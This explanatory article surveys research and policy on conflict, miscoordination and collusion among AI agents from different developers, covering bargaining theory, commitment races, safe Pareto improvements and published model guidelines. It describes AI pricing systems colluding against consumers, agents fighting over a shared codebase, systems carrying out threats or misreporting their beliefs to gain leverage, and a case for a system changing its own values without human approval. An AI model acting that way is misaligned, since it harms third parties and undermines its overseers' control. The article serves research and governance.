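# Governance interventions for conflicts among multiple AI systems

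## How separately built AI systems come into conflict

Governance interventions for conflicts among multiple AI systems are policies and institutions that aim to stop AI systems from different developers from harming each other, or people outside the dispute, when they interact. These systems are mostly AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. A developer trains the system, and a deployer, often a different company, puts it to use. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), groups of agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle.

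Most AI safety research studies whether a single system does what its owner wants. Two systems can each do what their owners want and still cause harm together, just as two loyal lawyers can pursue a ruinous lawsuit when both clients would have preferred to settle. Proposed remedies include agreements between developers, tests, legal duties and arrangements between states. Many assume that developers know what they are trying to prevent. In 2021, Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between advanced AI systems, asked what could be done when developers do not know this.

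### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by two things: whether the agents share a goal, and whether anyone outside wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when AI systems have the same goals but fail to work together. Drivers who all want to let an ambulance through can still block it if some pull over to the left and others to the right. Hammond and colleagues reproduced this with two language models, one trained on American rules for yielding and the other on Indian ones. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

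AI systems with differing goals are in conflict when their actions leave all of them worse off than an agreement they could have reached. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. This suits the user, but if every diner's assistant does it, nobody can get a table and the restaurants sit half empty.

Collusion is cooperation between AI systems that harms people outside the arrangement. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting software widely in 2017, and research cited by Hammond and colleagues found that margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, at drivers' expense. This can happen without the developers intending it, because a program that adjusts prices for profit can learn that undercutting a rival lowers its profits. Collusion also makes remedies harder to find, since a change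 that helps two pricing systems avoid a ruinous price war may also help them keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which come from the systems' goals and could get worse as the systems become more capable.

### Several fair agreements, and no way to choose

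Conflict is puzzling because everyone involved loses by it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that because war destroys value, under broad conditions some settlement exists that both states prefer to fighting. In his account, rational leaders fail to reach it mainly because they have reasons to misrepresent their strength and resolve or because they cannot commit to keeping a deal. He also assumed that rational parties with the same information hold the same beliefs. The theory of AI conflict addresses the same puzzle without that assumption.

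Bargaining failure happens when parties reach none of the agreements that both would have preferred to the outcome they got. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), traces it to two sources. One is the mixed-motive coordination problem, in which several acceptable agreements exist but each side prefers a different one.

The textbook case is a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to spend the evening together, but one would rather hear Bach and the other Stravinsky, and they must choose without consulting each other. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs, with the Bach lover's first:

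| | Stravinsky lover goes to Bach | Stravinsky lover goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach lover goes to Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bach lover goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once the friends are at the same concert, neither gains by leaving alone. Game theorists call such a stable pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. This game has two, and the payoffs don't determine which one to pick.

In a third equilibrium, each friend chooses at random and both expect the same payoff. Suppose the Stravinsky lover goes to Bach with probability *q*. The Bach lover then expects 3*q* from choosing Bach and 2(1 − *q*) from choosing Stravinsky, and will randomise only if the two are equal, which gives *q* = 2/5. The game is symmetric, so each friend picks their own favourite with probability 3/5. They meet at Bach with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and at Stravinsky just as often, so they miss each other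 with probability 13/25, or 52%. Each expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, less than the 2 they would get from meeting at the other's favourite concert.

Giving way does not always solve the problem, though. If both friends give way, they miss each other, just as they do when both insist. An AI system that accepts whatever the other side proposes is also easy to exploit, and Torges doubts that developers would tolerate one.

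The friends can solve this version of the game by tossing a coin they can both see, with heads for Bach and tails for Stravinsky, which gives each an average of 2.5. Because their positions mirror each other, the coin toss is fair by every impartial standard. Stastny and colleagues then change the payoffs to 4 and 1 for meeting at Bach, and 2 and 2 for meeting at Stravinsky, and the standards no longer agree. Bach gives the larger total (5 against 4), Stravinsky gives more to whoever does worse (2 against 1), and the coin toss gives the highest product of the two expected payoffs (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either concert), which is another long-established standard for a fair bargain. All three rules are reasonable, so two developers who each train a system to be fair but choose different rules may build systems that cannot agree.

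Torges gives a version with higher stakes. One AI system makes another a final offer to divide territory, and war follows if the other refuses. The second system may refuse, even though refusing looks irrational once the offer is made, because it is already committed to rejecting anything below its own standard of fairness as a protection against exploitation. It might have acquired that commitment in training or from human examples. Its overseers might also have built it in during a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does.

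### Different starting beliefs

Torges's other source of bargaining failure is the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability someone assigns to a possibility before seeing the evidence. Each side in a negotiation knows things the other does not, such as whether it is bluffing. The standard theory of such negotiations requires both sides to start with the same priors about these hidden facts, and to know that they do. AI systems trained by different organisations may not meet this requirement.

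*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats the agents that developers release as moves in a game between the developers, and uses a threat to show how conflict can arise. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose system A threatens to destroy assets worth 100 to system B unless B hands over 20. A may have committed itself to carrying out the threat, or it may be bluffing. B does best to pay if it thinks the chance that A is committed is above 20%, because refusing would then lose it more than 20 on average. Suppose A estimates that B puts this chance at 50%. A expects B to pay, so it commits itself. But B puts the chance at 10% and refuses. A carries out the threat at some loss to itself, and both are worse off than if B had paid. If both had started from the same probability and known it, the assets would have survived, because A would have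 made no threat at 10% and B would have paid at 50%.

Experience does not necessarily correct such errors. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who turns down low offers may dislike unfair treatment, or may be building a reputation for toughness to benefit from later. In Clifton's model the two motives add up, so a responder with weights of 0.15 for dislike and 0.05 for reputation behaves exactly like one with the weights reversed, and an observer can't tell them apart however many games it watches.

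The difference appears only when the observer becomes the proposer in a game that both sides know to be the last, where reputation no longer counts. If dislike was the stronger motive, the responder refuses anything under 15% of the pot. A proposer who is 90% sure that the motive was reputation will offer just over 5%, because that gives an expected 85.5% of the pot instead of a safe 85%. If the proposer is wrong, the responder refuses and both get nothing. Clifton concedes having picked a prior that produces a bad result. The example shows that data can fail to correct a bad prior, but not how often real systems would have one.

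### Why separate training makes mismatches likelier

During training, a system that fails to reach agreements usually earns less reward, so it adapts to the counterparts it meets there and will tend to do well against others like them. Torges argues that this becomes a problem when two developers work separately, because neither has any assurance that its system has trained against anything like the other's. Sharing a training method does not fully solve this, because random differences at the start of training can still produce systems that bargain in incompatible ways.

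Stastny and colleagues tested the idea by comparing pairs of agents that had learned together with pairs that had learned separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, and in a game where two players collect coins on a grid, cooperation fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same rule of fairness and sharply when they had different rules. The agents were small programs in toy games, and each had full knowledge of the other's rewards. Real systems would often lack that knowledge, but current agents can talk to each other, which these could not.

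Torges draws a loose parallel with people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48% of the money, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies that pair players from different cultures find that they cooperate less than players from the same culture. Torges considers this only weak evidence, since distrust of strangers alone would produce the same result.

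### What a developer may not know

Developer awareness means that a developer knows its system may come into conflict with other systems, and why. A developer can lack this awareness in more than one way. The division below is a working one and does not come from Torges.

A developer may not foresee that its system will meet others at all. A company trains a coding agent to look after a customer's software, and a month later the customer lets a rival's agent into the same files. (Agents with incompatible orders for one codebase fought each other in an Anthropic experiment in which none knew at first that the others existed, according to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026).)

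Other developers know their system will interact with separately built ones but don't expect conflict. For example, the developers of a purchasing agent know it will haggle with sellers' agents, but they assume that two competent negotiators will reach an agreement.

A developer may also know that a clash is possible but be unable to inspect the other system because a competitor keeps its details secret. Even full access might not be enough. Torges points out that a system's priors and decision rules may exist only implicitly in what it has learned, so the competitor that built it may be unable to identify them either.

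These gaps call for different remedies. A developer that has not thought about other agents may need only a warning. One that expects its system to interact smoothly with others needs evidence that sensible systems do clash. One that cannot inspect the other system gains little from more awareness and needs access, a test or an agreement. It is hard to say how common each gap is. Hammond and colleagues observed in early 2025 that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact, but any of the three gaps could explain this, and so could developers understanding the problem but seeing no profit in solving it.

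### Torges's three groups of measures

Torges suggests three groups of measures. One group raises awareness, without which Torges thinks a solution is much less likely. For example, researchers could build benchmarks that show machine-learning engineers how well agents cooperate when their developers have not coordinated.

Another group of interventions makes it easier for developers to reach agreements. Developers who understand the problem still have to agree on a solution, and since each solution favours some of them over others, they face a Bach or Stravinsky game themselves. They can aim for compatible systems, which are built separately but bargain in ways that fit together well enough to avoid damaging conflict. Or they can build a joint system, a single AI system that several developers make together instead of each making their own. Standards bodies and industry forums such as the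 Partnership on AI could host the talks, and researchers could look for a solution obvious enough for everyone to settle on.

The remaining interventions are for developers who stay unaware of the problem. Torges proposes training environments or tournaments in which systems from different laboratories interact, and mandatory cross-developer testing, in which systems from different developers run against each other in a closed environment before release. Rules for shared environments (the marketplaces, platforms, codebases and networks where agents of different owners act) could work similarly, as could some legal duties. A developer can notice that its agent keeps losing deals in a tournament without understanding the prior selection problem. But someone has to set up the tournament and choose games that reveal the dangerous mismatches. These measures therefore still require a regulator,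 standards body or platform owner to be aware of the problem, even if not every developer is.

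## The view that well-aligned, capable AI systems will avoid conflict by themselves

If conflict leaves every side worse off, capable AI systems have a reason to avoid it even without policy. Developers would not need to foresee clashes, because their systems would foresee and settle them. The argument for this view is that capable systems will find agreements that people miss, and that systems that want what their owners want will share their wish to avoid ruinous fights.

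Fearon's account of war supports the part about capability, because AI systems may be able to prove their strength and bind themselves to a deal, which states often cannot do. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) describes two methods, neither of which is available to states. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Two systems could exchange and inspect copies of themselves until each knew what commitments the other had made. To make a treaty hold, they could also build a successor together whose goal is to carry it out.

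Even researchers who study AI conflict agree with part of this view. An overview of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work accepts that superintelligent systems will often find ways to cooperate, and that people with aligned AI assistants will be better able than people today to improve cooperation among AI systems.

### When separate work on conflict is redundant

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask what must be true for work on conflict to achieve anything beyond ordinary work on alignment and capabilities. They discuss only technical work, but much of their reasoning carries over to policy, since a rule that makes developers do redundant work is itself redundant. They name four conditions, and at least one in each row of this table must hold:

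| Question | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Will AI systems fail to avoid conflict? | *Conflict isn't costly*: no outcome exists that all the systems prefer to fighting. *Capabilities aren't sufficient*: systems able to start a conflict that harms them all may still be unable to avoid it. |
| Can work on conflict add to alignment? | *Intent alignment isn't sufficient*: systems that try to do what their overseers want may still fight in ways the overseers would reject on reflection. *Intent alignment isn't necessary*: developers can make systems less prone to conflict even if alignment fails. |

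Conflict is rarely costless, which supports the optimists' view. For it to be costless, a system would have to care only about harming another, or prefer punishing its opponent forever to accepting a second-best outcome. Clifton considers both unlikely. Milder spite is easier to imagine, because developers who select agents by their scores relative to rivals reward them for lowering their rivals' scores. A mildly spiteful system would still lose by fighting, but it would accept fewer settlements.

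This view assumes that systems are well aligned, so it offers no help if alignment fails, whereas training systems to be less spiteful might still help in that case. The dispute is therefore about whether capability and alignment are enough to avoid conflict, rather than whether alignment is necessary. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni add that this disagreement is mostly about how likely and how large the conflicts would be, which their conditions do not settle.

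### Revealing a secret only to those who cannot misuse it

Being able to prove a fact is often enough to end a dispute about it. If strong parties can prove their strength, everyone assumes that whoever stays silent is weak, so even moderately strong parties have a reason to prove theirs. This reasoning fails when the proof also reveals something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. One could let foreign inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences.

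Suppose, for example, that two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and war costs each side 10. Country B would win a war with probability 70% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so war is worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one. Country A can make one offer, and it thinks there is a one in four chance that B is strong. If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B goes to war, which is worth 20 to A. The low offer is worth 65 to A on average, so A makes it, and the countries fight whenever B is strong.

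A and B would both do better if a strong B could prove its strength and take 65, leaving A with 35. But suppose A could use what the inspectors learn to make a sneak attack that reduces B's payoff by 25. A would offer a strong B 60, the least it would accept, and then attack, leaving B with 35. B therefore does better to keep that information secret and fight.

With conditional disclosure, B reveals everything, but only to a counterpart that has already bound itself to the 65–35 split and to not exploiting the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when all parties can make their disclosures and commitments depend on each other's, they can reach efficient outcomes (ones where nobody can gain without someone else losing) in equilibrium, provided each party gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it.

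Programs that each wait for the other to cooperate first could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate without checking with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the others, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%. To protect their secrets, AI systems could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment where the copies read each other's code. The copies would report only what each side's commitments allow, and if one tried to pass on anything more, the environment would delete everything inside it.

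The proof shows that a good agreement can be stable once every system has a suitable commitment in place, but not that separately built systems will arrive at such commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency at the time of writing. They also doubt that independently trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated. This weakens the optimists' case, because the commitments may work only if developers have already thought about conflict.

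### Bargaining as before, with less to lose

Conditional disclosure does not help parties who know everything about each other and still insist on different terms. For such cases, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes changing the instructions each party gives its delegate. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the delegates bargain, so the parties do not have to predict what would have happened without it.

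In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a delegate it trusts. By default, each delegate either demands the desert and sends an army to take it, or yields it and uses the army only for defence. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their delegates to raise no army but to bargain as if a clash of demands would still cost each side 3. The table gives the real value of each outcome to the two countries:

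| Delegates' choices | By default, with armies | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates act on the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that they now reach a harmless stand-off where they would have gone to war.

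The delegates must pretend that a clash would be harmful, because delegates who treated it as harmless would always demand the desert. Demanding would pay 1 instead of 0 if the other delegate also demanded it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other did not. A country whose delegate would have won 2 by default would then get only 1. Each country must also make its new instructions depend on the other country's, or one could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

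Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is demanding for real AI systems, because they would have to treat a pretend war exactly like a real one.

An ordinary compromise can fail even when both sides can sign binding contracts. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each player dares or swerves. If one dares and the other swerves, the player who dares gets 5 and the player who swerves gets 1. If both players expect to get 5, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who gets it, because the toss is worth only 3 on average.

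In one version of the game, the players can instead use side payments to replace every payoff with half its old value plus 2.5. Each player then gets -2 instead of -9 if they crash and 4 instead of 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, the winner gets 5 and the loser gets 3. Both players can accept this while still expecting to win. The extra value comes from an outcome worth 8 in total, which the players can't reach in ordinary play because one would have to take nothing and trust the other to share. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made safe improvements available substantially more often than earlier methods did.

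In another version, each side keeps its usual strategy and adds a fallback for when the strategies clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) call this renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. For instance, two AI systems whose talks had failed could simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one.

In a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use these improvements by default. It mainly worries that people or early AI systems will rule them out by accident. One such improvement is for a system to adopt a surrogate goal, such as keeping a harmless button unpressed, so that opponents threaten that goal instead of what the system's owner cares about. A developer might forbid its system to change its values without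 human approval, which is a sensible safety rule, but the rule would also stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a disaster had left nobody to ask.

The agenda also describes a problem familiar from insurance, which is that a party may demand more if it expects failed talks to do little harm. Others will therefore join only if they can tell that it has not raised its demands.

### Torges's replies

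Torges disputes that alignment removes the danger of conflict, and uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an analogy. The American and Soviet governments would both have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, so both were broadly aligned with human values. They still came close to nuclear war, although both would probably have preferred complete surrender to it. An owner who dreads war also wants to win the dispute, and an AI system aligned with that owner will pursue both goals. In Torges's view, alignment would be enough only if the two systems had identical goals and both knew it.

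The analogy shows that war remains possible even when both sides dread it. It is less informative about capability, since Kennedy and Khrushchev did reach a settlement without being able to inspect each other's intentions or sign self-enforcing treaties. Torges argues that superintelligent versions of the two leaders could still have failed, because being good at bargaining does not settle which of several fair rules to use. In the uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, a brilliant negotiator can work out what all three rules recommend and still not know which one the other side will insist on.

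Full transparency doesn't remove this difficulty either. Clifton points out that systems must sometimes commit before they know what others have committed to, most dangerously in a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and that can check on each other only after a delay. By the time they can check, they are committed to demands that total 120%. Either could have promised to back down if their demands conflicted, but that promise would encourage the other to demand more. Transparency can even make matters worse, because an aggressive commitment becomes more attractive when others can verify it, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes.

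Torges argues that if the systems try to agree on a rule before they bargain, choosing the rule is itself a bargain that can fail for the same reasons, because every rule favours someone. Agreeing on how to choose the rule raises the same problem. In the uneven game, even tossing a coin between the concerts is not neutral, because one of the three competing rules recommends it. Safe Pareto improvements also have this problem when several are available and each side prefers a different one.

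The regress shows that agreement is not guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. People who disagree about procedure often settle on one anyway. There is also a partial theoretical solution. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, work by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé identifies conditions under which each party would choose to join the same safe improvement and would end up no worse off than if it had given in to the others completely. But these conditions are demanding. The parties must commit independently, be able to verify how the others would have responded to different commitments, and not expect anyone who stays out to bargain harder against those who join.

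Torges's last reply is that training may fix a system's priors or its preferred bargaining rule before the system is wise enough to revise them. This could happen by accident or because the developer wanted an advantage. Clifton adds that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect each other or design more transparent successors. Even a system that could redesign itself might delay doing so for fear of falling behind a rival. This argument is hard for optimists to answer because, even if they are right about mature systems, there would still be a dangerous period before those systems exist.

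### Whether reasonable agents could agree on principles

Torges considers the counter-reply that advanced agents might deliberate about what a fair bargain requires until they find principles both can accept. People have made some progress this way. The mathematician John Nash derived the rule of the highest product from a short list of conditions that a fair bargain should meet. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later replaced one of the conditions and arrived at a different rule, so careful reasoning does not always lead to a single answer. But the agents may not need a single answer, because to escape the regress they only have to find a rule that each prefers to continuing the dispute.

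This assumes that training produces agents that reason in this way and act on their conclusions even when doing so is worse for their owners. Torges sees no guarantee that training will do this. The agents also need enough time, and neither can have already committed to a demand. Each must be able to tell whether the other is deliberating sincerely or just looking for principles that suit it, since an agent that is open to argument will lose to one that only pretends to be. Developers could train and test for sincere deliberation, but that is work on conflict, which is unnecessary according to this view.

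### What the view means for policy

If this view is right, governments and developers should focus on alignment. Agreements on compatible systems and mandatory cross-developer testing would add costs and delays without preventing much conflict, and developers' ignorance of the problem would do little harm.

Even then, the view would apply only to mature, aligned systems, not to the less capable agents that come before them. Systems that avoid conflict could also still collude. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn that AI systems that are better at cooperating may also be better at colluding against people, so the case for rules against collusion would remain and might grow stronger.

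If the optimists are wrong, waiting could do great harm, and the overview of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research lists several ways this could happen. Alignment may fail before anyone has aligned assistants to help with the problem. Early aligned systems will already have to bargain over the design of their successors, and a bad commitment at that stage could bind all later systems. Competition may push developers straight to highly capable systems, or events may move too fast for anyone to work out a solution.

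Preparing for conflicts that never happen would mostly waste effort, but it could also do harm. Clifton cautions that making AI commitments somewhat more credible, but not perfectly credible, might encourage more threats and increase the losses from conflict. This favours measures that take little effort and keep options open. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests testing whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, adding good material on safe Pareto improvements to training data, and writing exceptions for surrogate goals into rules against value change. It reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. That evidence is anecdotal, but it gives developers a reason to test for this ability rather than assume it will come with general capability.

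## Telling developers about the problem and helping them agree on compatible systems

Before their systems meet, developers could agree on how those systems will bargain, much as rival railway companies agree on the width of the track. The regress described above applies to developers too, since any rule they choose will favour one of them. But Torges argues that developers are better placed to get past it than their systems are.

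### Why developers may agree where their systems would not

Developers might agree on compatible systems mainly because they can't easily tell what goals their future systems will have or which rule of fairness would favour them. They can be much more confident that a ruinous conflict would be bad.

The payoffs of the concert game show the effect. A developer gets 3 if the developers agree on the rule that favours it, 2 if they agree on the other, and nothing if they fail to agree. If it knows which rule favours it, it gains 1 by getting its way. If it has only a 55% chance of being right, its preferred rule is worth 2.55 on average and the other 2.45, so getting its way gains it only 0.1, while failing to agree still loses it about 2.5. If the developers have no idea who would gain, the two rules are worth the same to them, and they only have to pick one together, which they can do by talking.

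Human psychology may also help developers agree. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and to care little about the difference between a very large prize and an enormous one. Both tendencies make them more willing to give up part of a prize to avoid a catastrophe, and Torges expects these tendencies to be weaker in AI systems. People also share an evolutionary history and, increasingly, a culture, which makes it easier to agree on what is fair.

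Torges also borrows an argument from the political scientist Oran Young that negotiators are less likely to end up in a stalemate when they can't see every possible deal, because they have to explore the options together first instead of going straight to fighting over the deal that suits each of them best. But they may also settle for a deal that leaves both with less than they could have had, and Torges concedes that this loss could be large if the resources of space are at stake.

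These arguments are weaker the more developers know about which rules would benefit them. A company whose agents mostly work for buyers already has a reason to prefer rules that favour buyers, and one that expects to build the most powerful system has a reason to prefer rules that reward power. Companies like these will learn more about their interests as their systems mature, so agreement should be easiest early on, when developers also know least about how to implement it.

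### What happens when developers move first, together or repeatedly

Torges examines the developers' choice with a simple model in which two developers both understand the problem, have the technical means to solve it, and can coordinate with almost no effort or expense. The outcome then depends on the order in which they act.

If one developer moves first, agreement is close to certain. Suppose it releases a system that divides gains by the rule it prefers. The second developer may prefer a different rule, but it would gain nothing from a system that clashes with the first, so it adapts. A developer can get the same result without releasing anything if it can credibly commit to a rule, for example by letting others inspect its system. In practice, the second developer also has to find out which rule the first developer's system uses, and the first developer may not know.

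If two developers choose their systems' rules at the same time, the rules may or may not be compatible. Torges expects this kind of simultaneous choice in a close race, because each developer fixes its design before seeing the other's.

If the game repeats, as when developers release one version after another, they get more chances to agree but also a reason to hold out. A developer that gets 2 in each round under its rival's rule loses that 2 if it refuses to go along for one round. If the rival then gives way, the developer gets 1 more in every later round and is ahead after three of them. If both developers reason this way, they may clash for a long time. That might be tolerable for shopping assistants, but not for systems where one failed round could start a war.

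Torges concludes that only a clear lead makes agreement nearly certain in this model, and a developer that far ahead may gain a decisive advantage over everyone anyway. In the other two cases, agreement is more likely if developers are unsure who would gain from which rule. If they can't tell at all, Torges considers agreement assured, provided that they know about the problem, can talk to each other and can coordinate easily.

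Once developers agree on compatible systems, the agreement should need little enforcement. In a coordination game, a developer that drops the shared rule harms itself, because its system then clashes with the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by breaking a deal to cooperate, so somebody has to watch for cheating.

This is true of choosing a rule, but not of everything the rule requires. If the shared rule gives more to whichever side has more to lose, a developer gains by training its system to exaggerate its losses. Torges therefore includes ways to identify and punish defection among the things developers might agree on. Punishment is also risky, because a system may punish cheating that never happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists such errors among the causes of conflict and compares them to the false alarm of a nuclear launch faced by the Soviet officer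 Stanislav Petrov.

### What they could agree on

With current methods, developers can't write a bargaining rule directly into a system, because the rule exists only implicitly in what the system has learned. They can agree on things that shape the rule and adopt some of these without the rest.

Developers could agree on a shared standard of fairness, such as the largest total benefit or the best result for whoever does worse. They might not have to settle on a single standard, though. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a partial solution in which each system learns to bargain by several standards, and the systems then follow a set protocol to choose between them. The developers would have to agree only on the protocol, although that choice could also favour one side.

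Developers could also agree on a procedure for high-stakes negotiations. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes one called collaborative game specification. Each system reports its view of the situation, including what each side can do, what the outcomes are worth and how likely it is that a threat is a bluff. The systems combine these reports into one model using a method agreed in advance, then apply an agreed standard of fairness to it.

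In the threat example given earlier, one system expected its opponent to think the threat was 50% likely to be real, but the opponent thought it was 10% likely. If both had accepted the average of 30%, the opponent would have paid and the assets would have survived. But averaging also gives each system a reason to misreport its estimate. And, as the Center acknowledges, averaging doesn't help when systems have already committed to incompatible demands.

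A neutral AI mediator might make honest reports safer. *Cooperative AI and Governance* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024) suggests that parties could tell an AI system which compromises they might accept, and the system would reveal them to nobody. If the mediator found no acceptable deal, it would erase everything it had learned. The proposal is meant for human disputes, where negotiators fear looking weak to their own side, but AI systems that need to hide their limits have a similar problem.

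Developers could also align their training by using similar rewards, training their systems against similar counterparts or ruling out the same strategies. If their systems have a separate component for bargaining, they could coordinate on that alone. Torges suggests giving common instructions to the people who approve or reject a system's behaviour during training. Otherwise one company's staff might reward a firm refusal that another company's staff would mark down.

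Finally, developers that use written instructions to shape their systems' behaviour could adopt the same text on high-stakes bargaining. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such guidelines, so anyone can check how similar they are.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about other agents

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its AI model, Claude. It covers negotiations in which Claude represents one person and another AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, represents someone else. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other agents if they are courteous too, but it need not follow their instructions and can treat them with suspicion if they prove hostile. Anthropic expects to provide more detailed guidance on work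 involving several AI models.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set an unusually high standard of honesty: Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, though it may withhold information. This could help with conflicts that start from different beliefs, because an opponent that trusted the rule could believe Claude's threats and refusals. But the opponent would also have to trust that training had made Claude follow the rule, and would still have to guess at whatever Claude withheld.

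The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) concentrates on whose instructions a model should follow and the limits on what it may do. Models should not obey instructions found in tool results or quoted text unless someone entitled to delegate authority to that material has done so. A model that acts on its own must keep to a scope agreed with its user, which covers permitted goals, side effects such as spending, and when to ask for approval. If it delegates work, the agents it uses must keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop. It should judge how trustworthy a counterparty is and prefer actions that disrupt other people as little as possible. It needs explicit authorisation to deceive others or acquire resources.

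OpenAI introduced its principles on scope and side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The main changes it listed for the August 2026 version concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about the model's abilities, and none of them deals with how the model interacts with other agents.

Suppose a Claude agent is selling a used machine for an owner who would accept $6,000, and an OpenAI agent is buying for someone who would pay up to $8,000. Under these guidelines, Claude won't invent a rival bidder, the OpenAI agent won't exceed its budget, and neither will take orders from the other. But any price between $6,000 and $8,000 is consistent with the guidelines, which don't specify which price is fair or what either agent should do if the other refuses to change its offer.

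Claude has no special instructions for reasoning about a copy of itself, at least not in the terms that decision theorists use. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic does not explicitly discuss functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the rule it follows, which matters when the other side follows the same rule.

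Written guidelines would still be a convenient place to record an agreement. Both companies have released their documents for anyone to use, so a competitor could copy a passage on bargaining without asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that published rules help people coordinate even when they disagree, and that changes to them have to be explicit. It also argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs a model should make, which is similar to what Torges says about rules of fairness.

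Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, and accepts that this makes Claude less predictable. However, Askell and Carlsmith see a case for firm rules where others would have a reason to manipulate a model without them. This applies well to bargaining, where the other party can gain by manipulating the model.

An agreement between developers would also have to prevent their customers from undoing it. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and businesses that deploy its models can override many of the default rules. If a fairness rule were one of these defaults, a business could switch it off to gain an edge in negotiations. OpenAI would have to put the rule at a level that customers can't change, and it reserves the highest level for rules it considers necessary across its whole range of users.

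Published guidelines also do not guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec for the present or up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that its models do not fully follow it. Anthropic's guidelines do not fully fit some of its specialised models. A competitor would have to check how a model actually bargains before relying on its developer's guidelines.

### Forums, focal points and technical standards

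Developers need somewhere to negotiate. Torges expects that a standing forum, such as a standards body, would give the talks a structure and let developers negotiate several issues together. For example, a company that conceded on the rule of fairness might get its preferred format for safety tests in return.

Developers also need a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that everyone expects the others to choose it. For example, two people who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. An equal split is a natural focal point when strangers divide money, but less so when one side has contributed more or needs more. Torges therefore wants researchers to look for better focal points and the AI safety community to promote them.

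Specialists in different organisations who share an understanding of a problem have often helped states reach agreements. Such experts could explain to developers how the worst conflicts between AI systems might come about and how to prevent them. Developers could also build trust by agreeing on easier matters first. Rival states do something similar with confidence-building measures, such as giving notice of military exercises so that nobody mistakes them for an attack.

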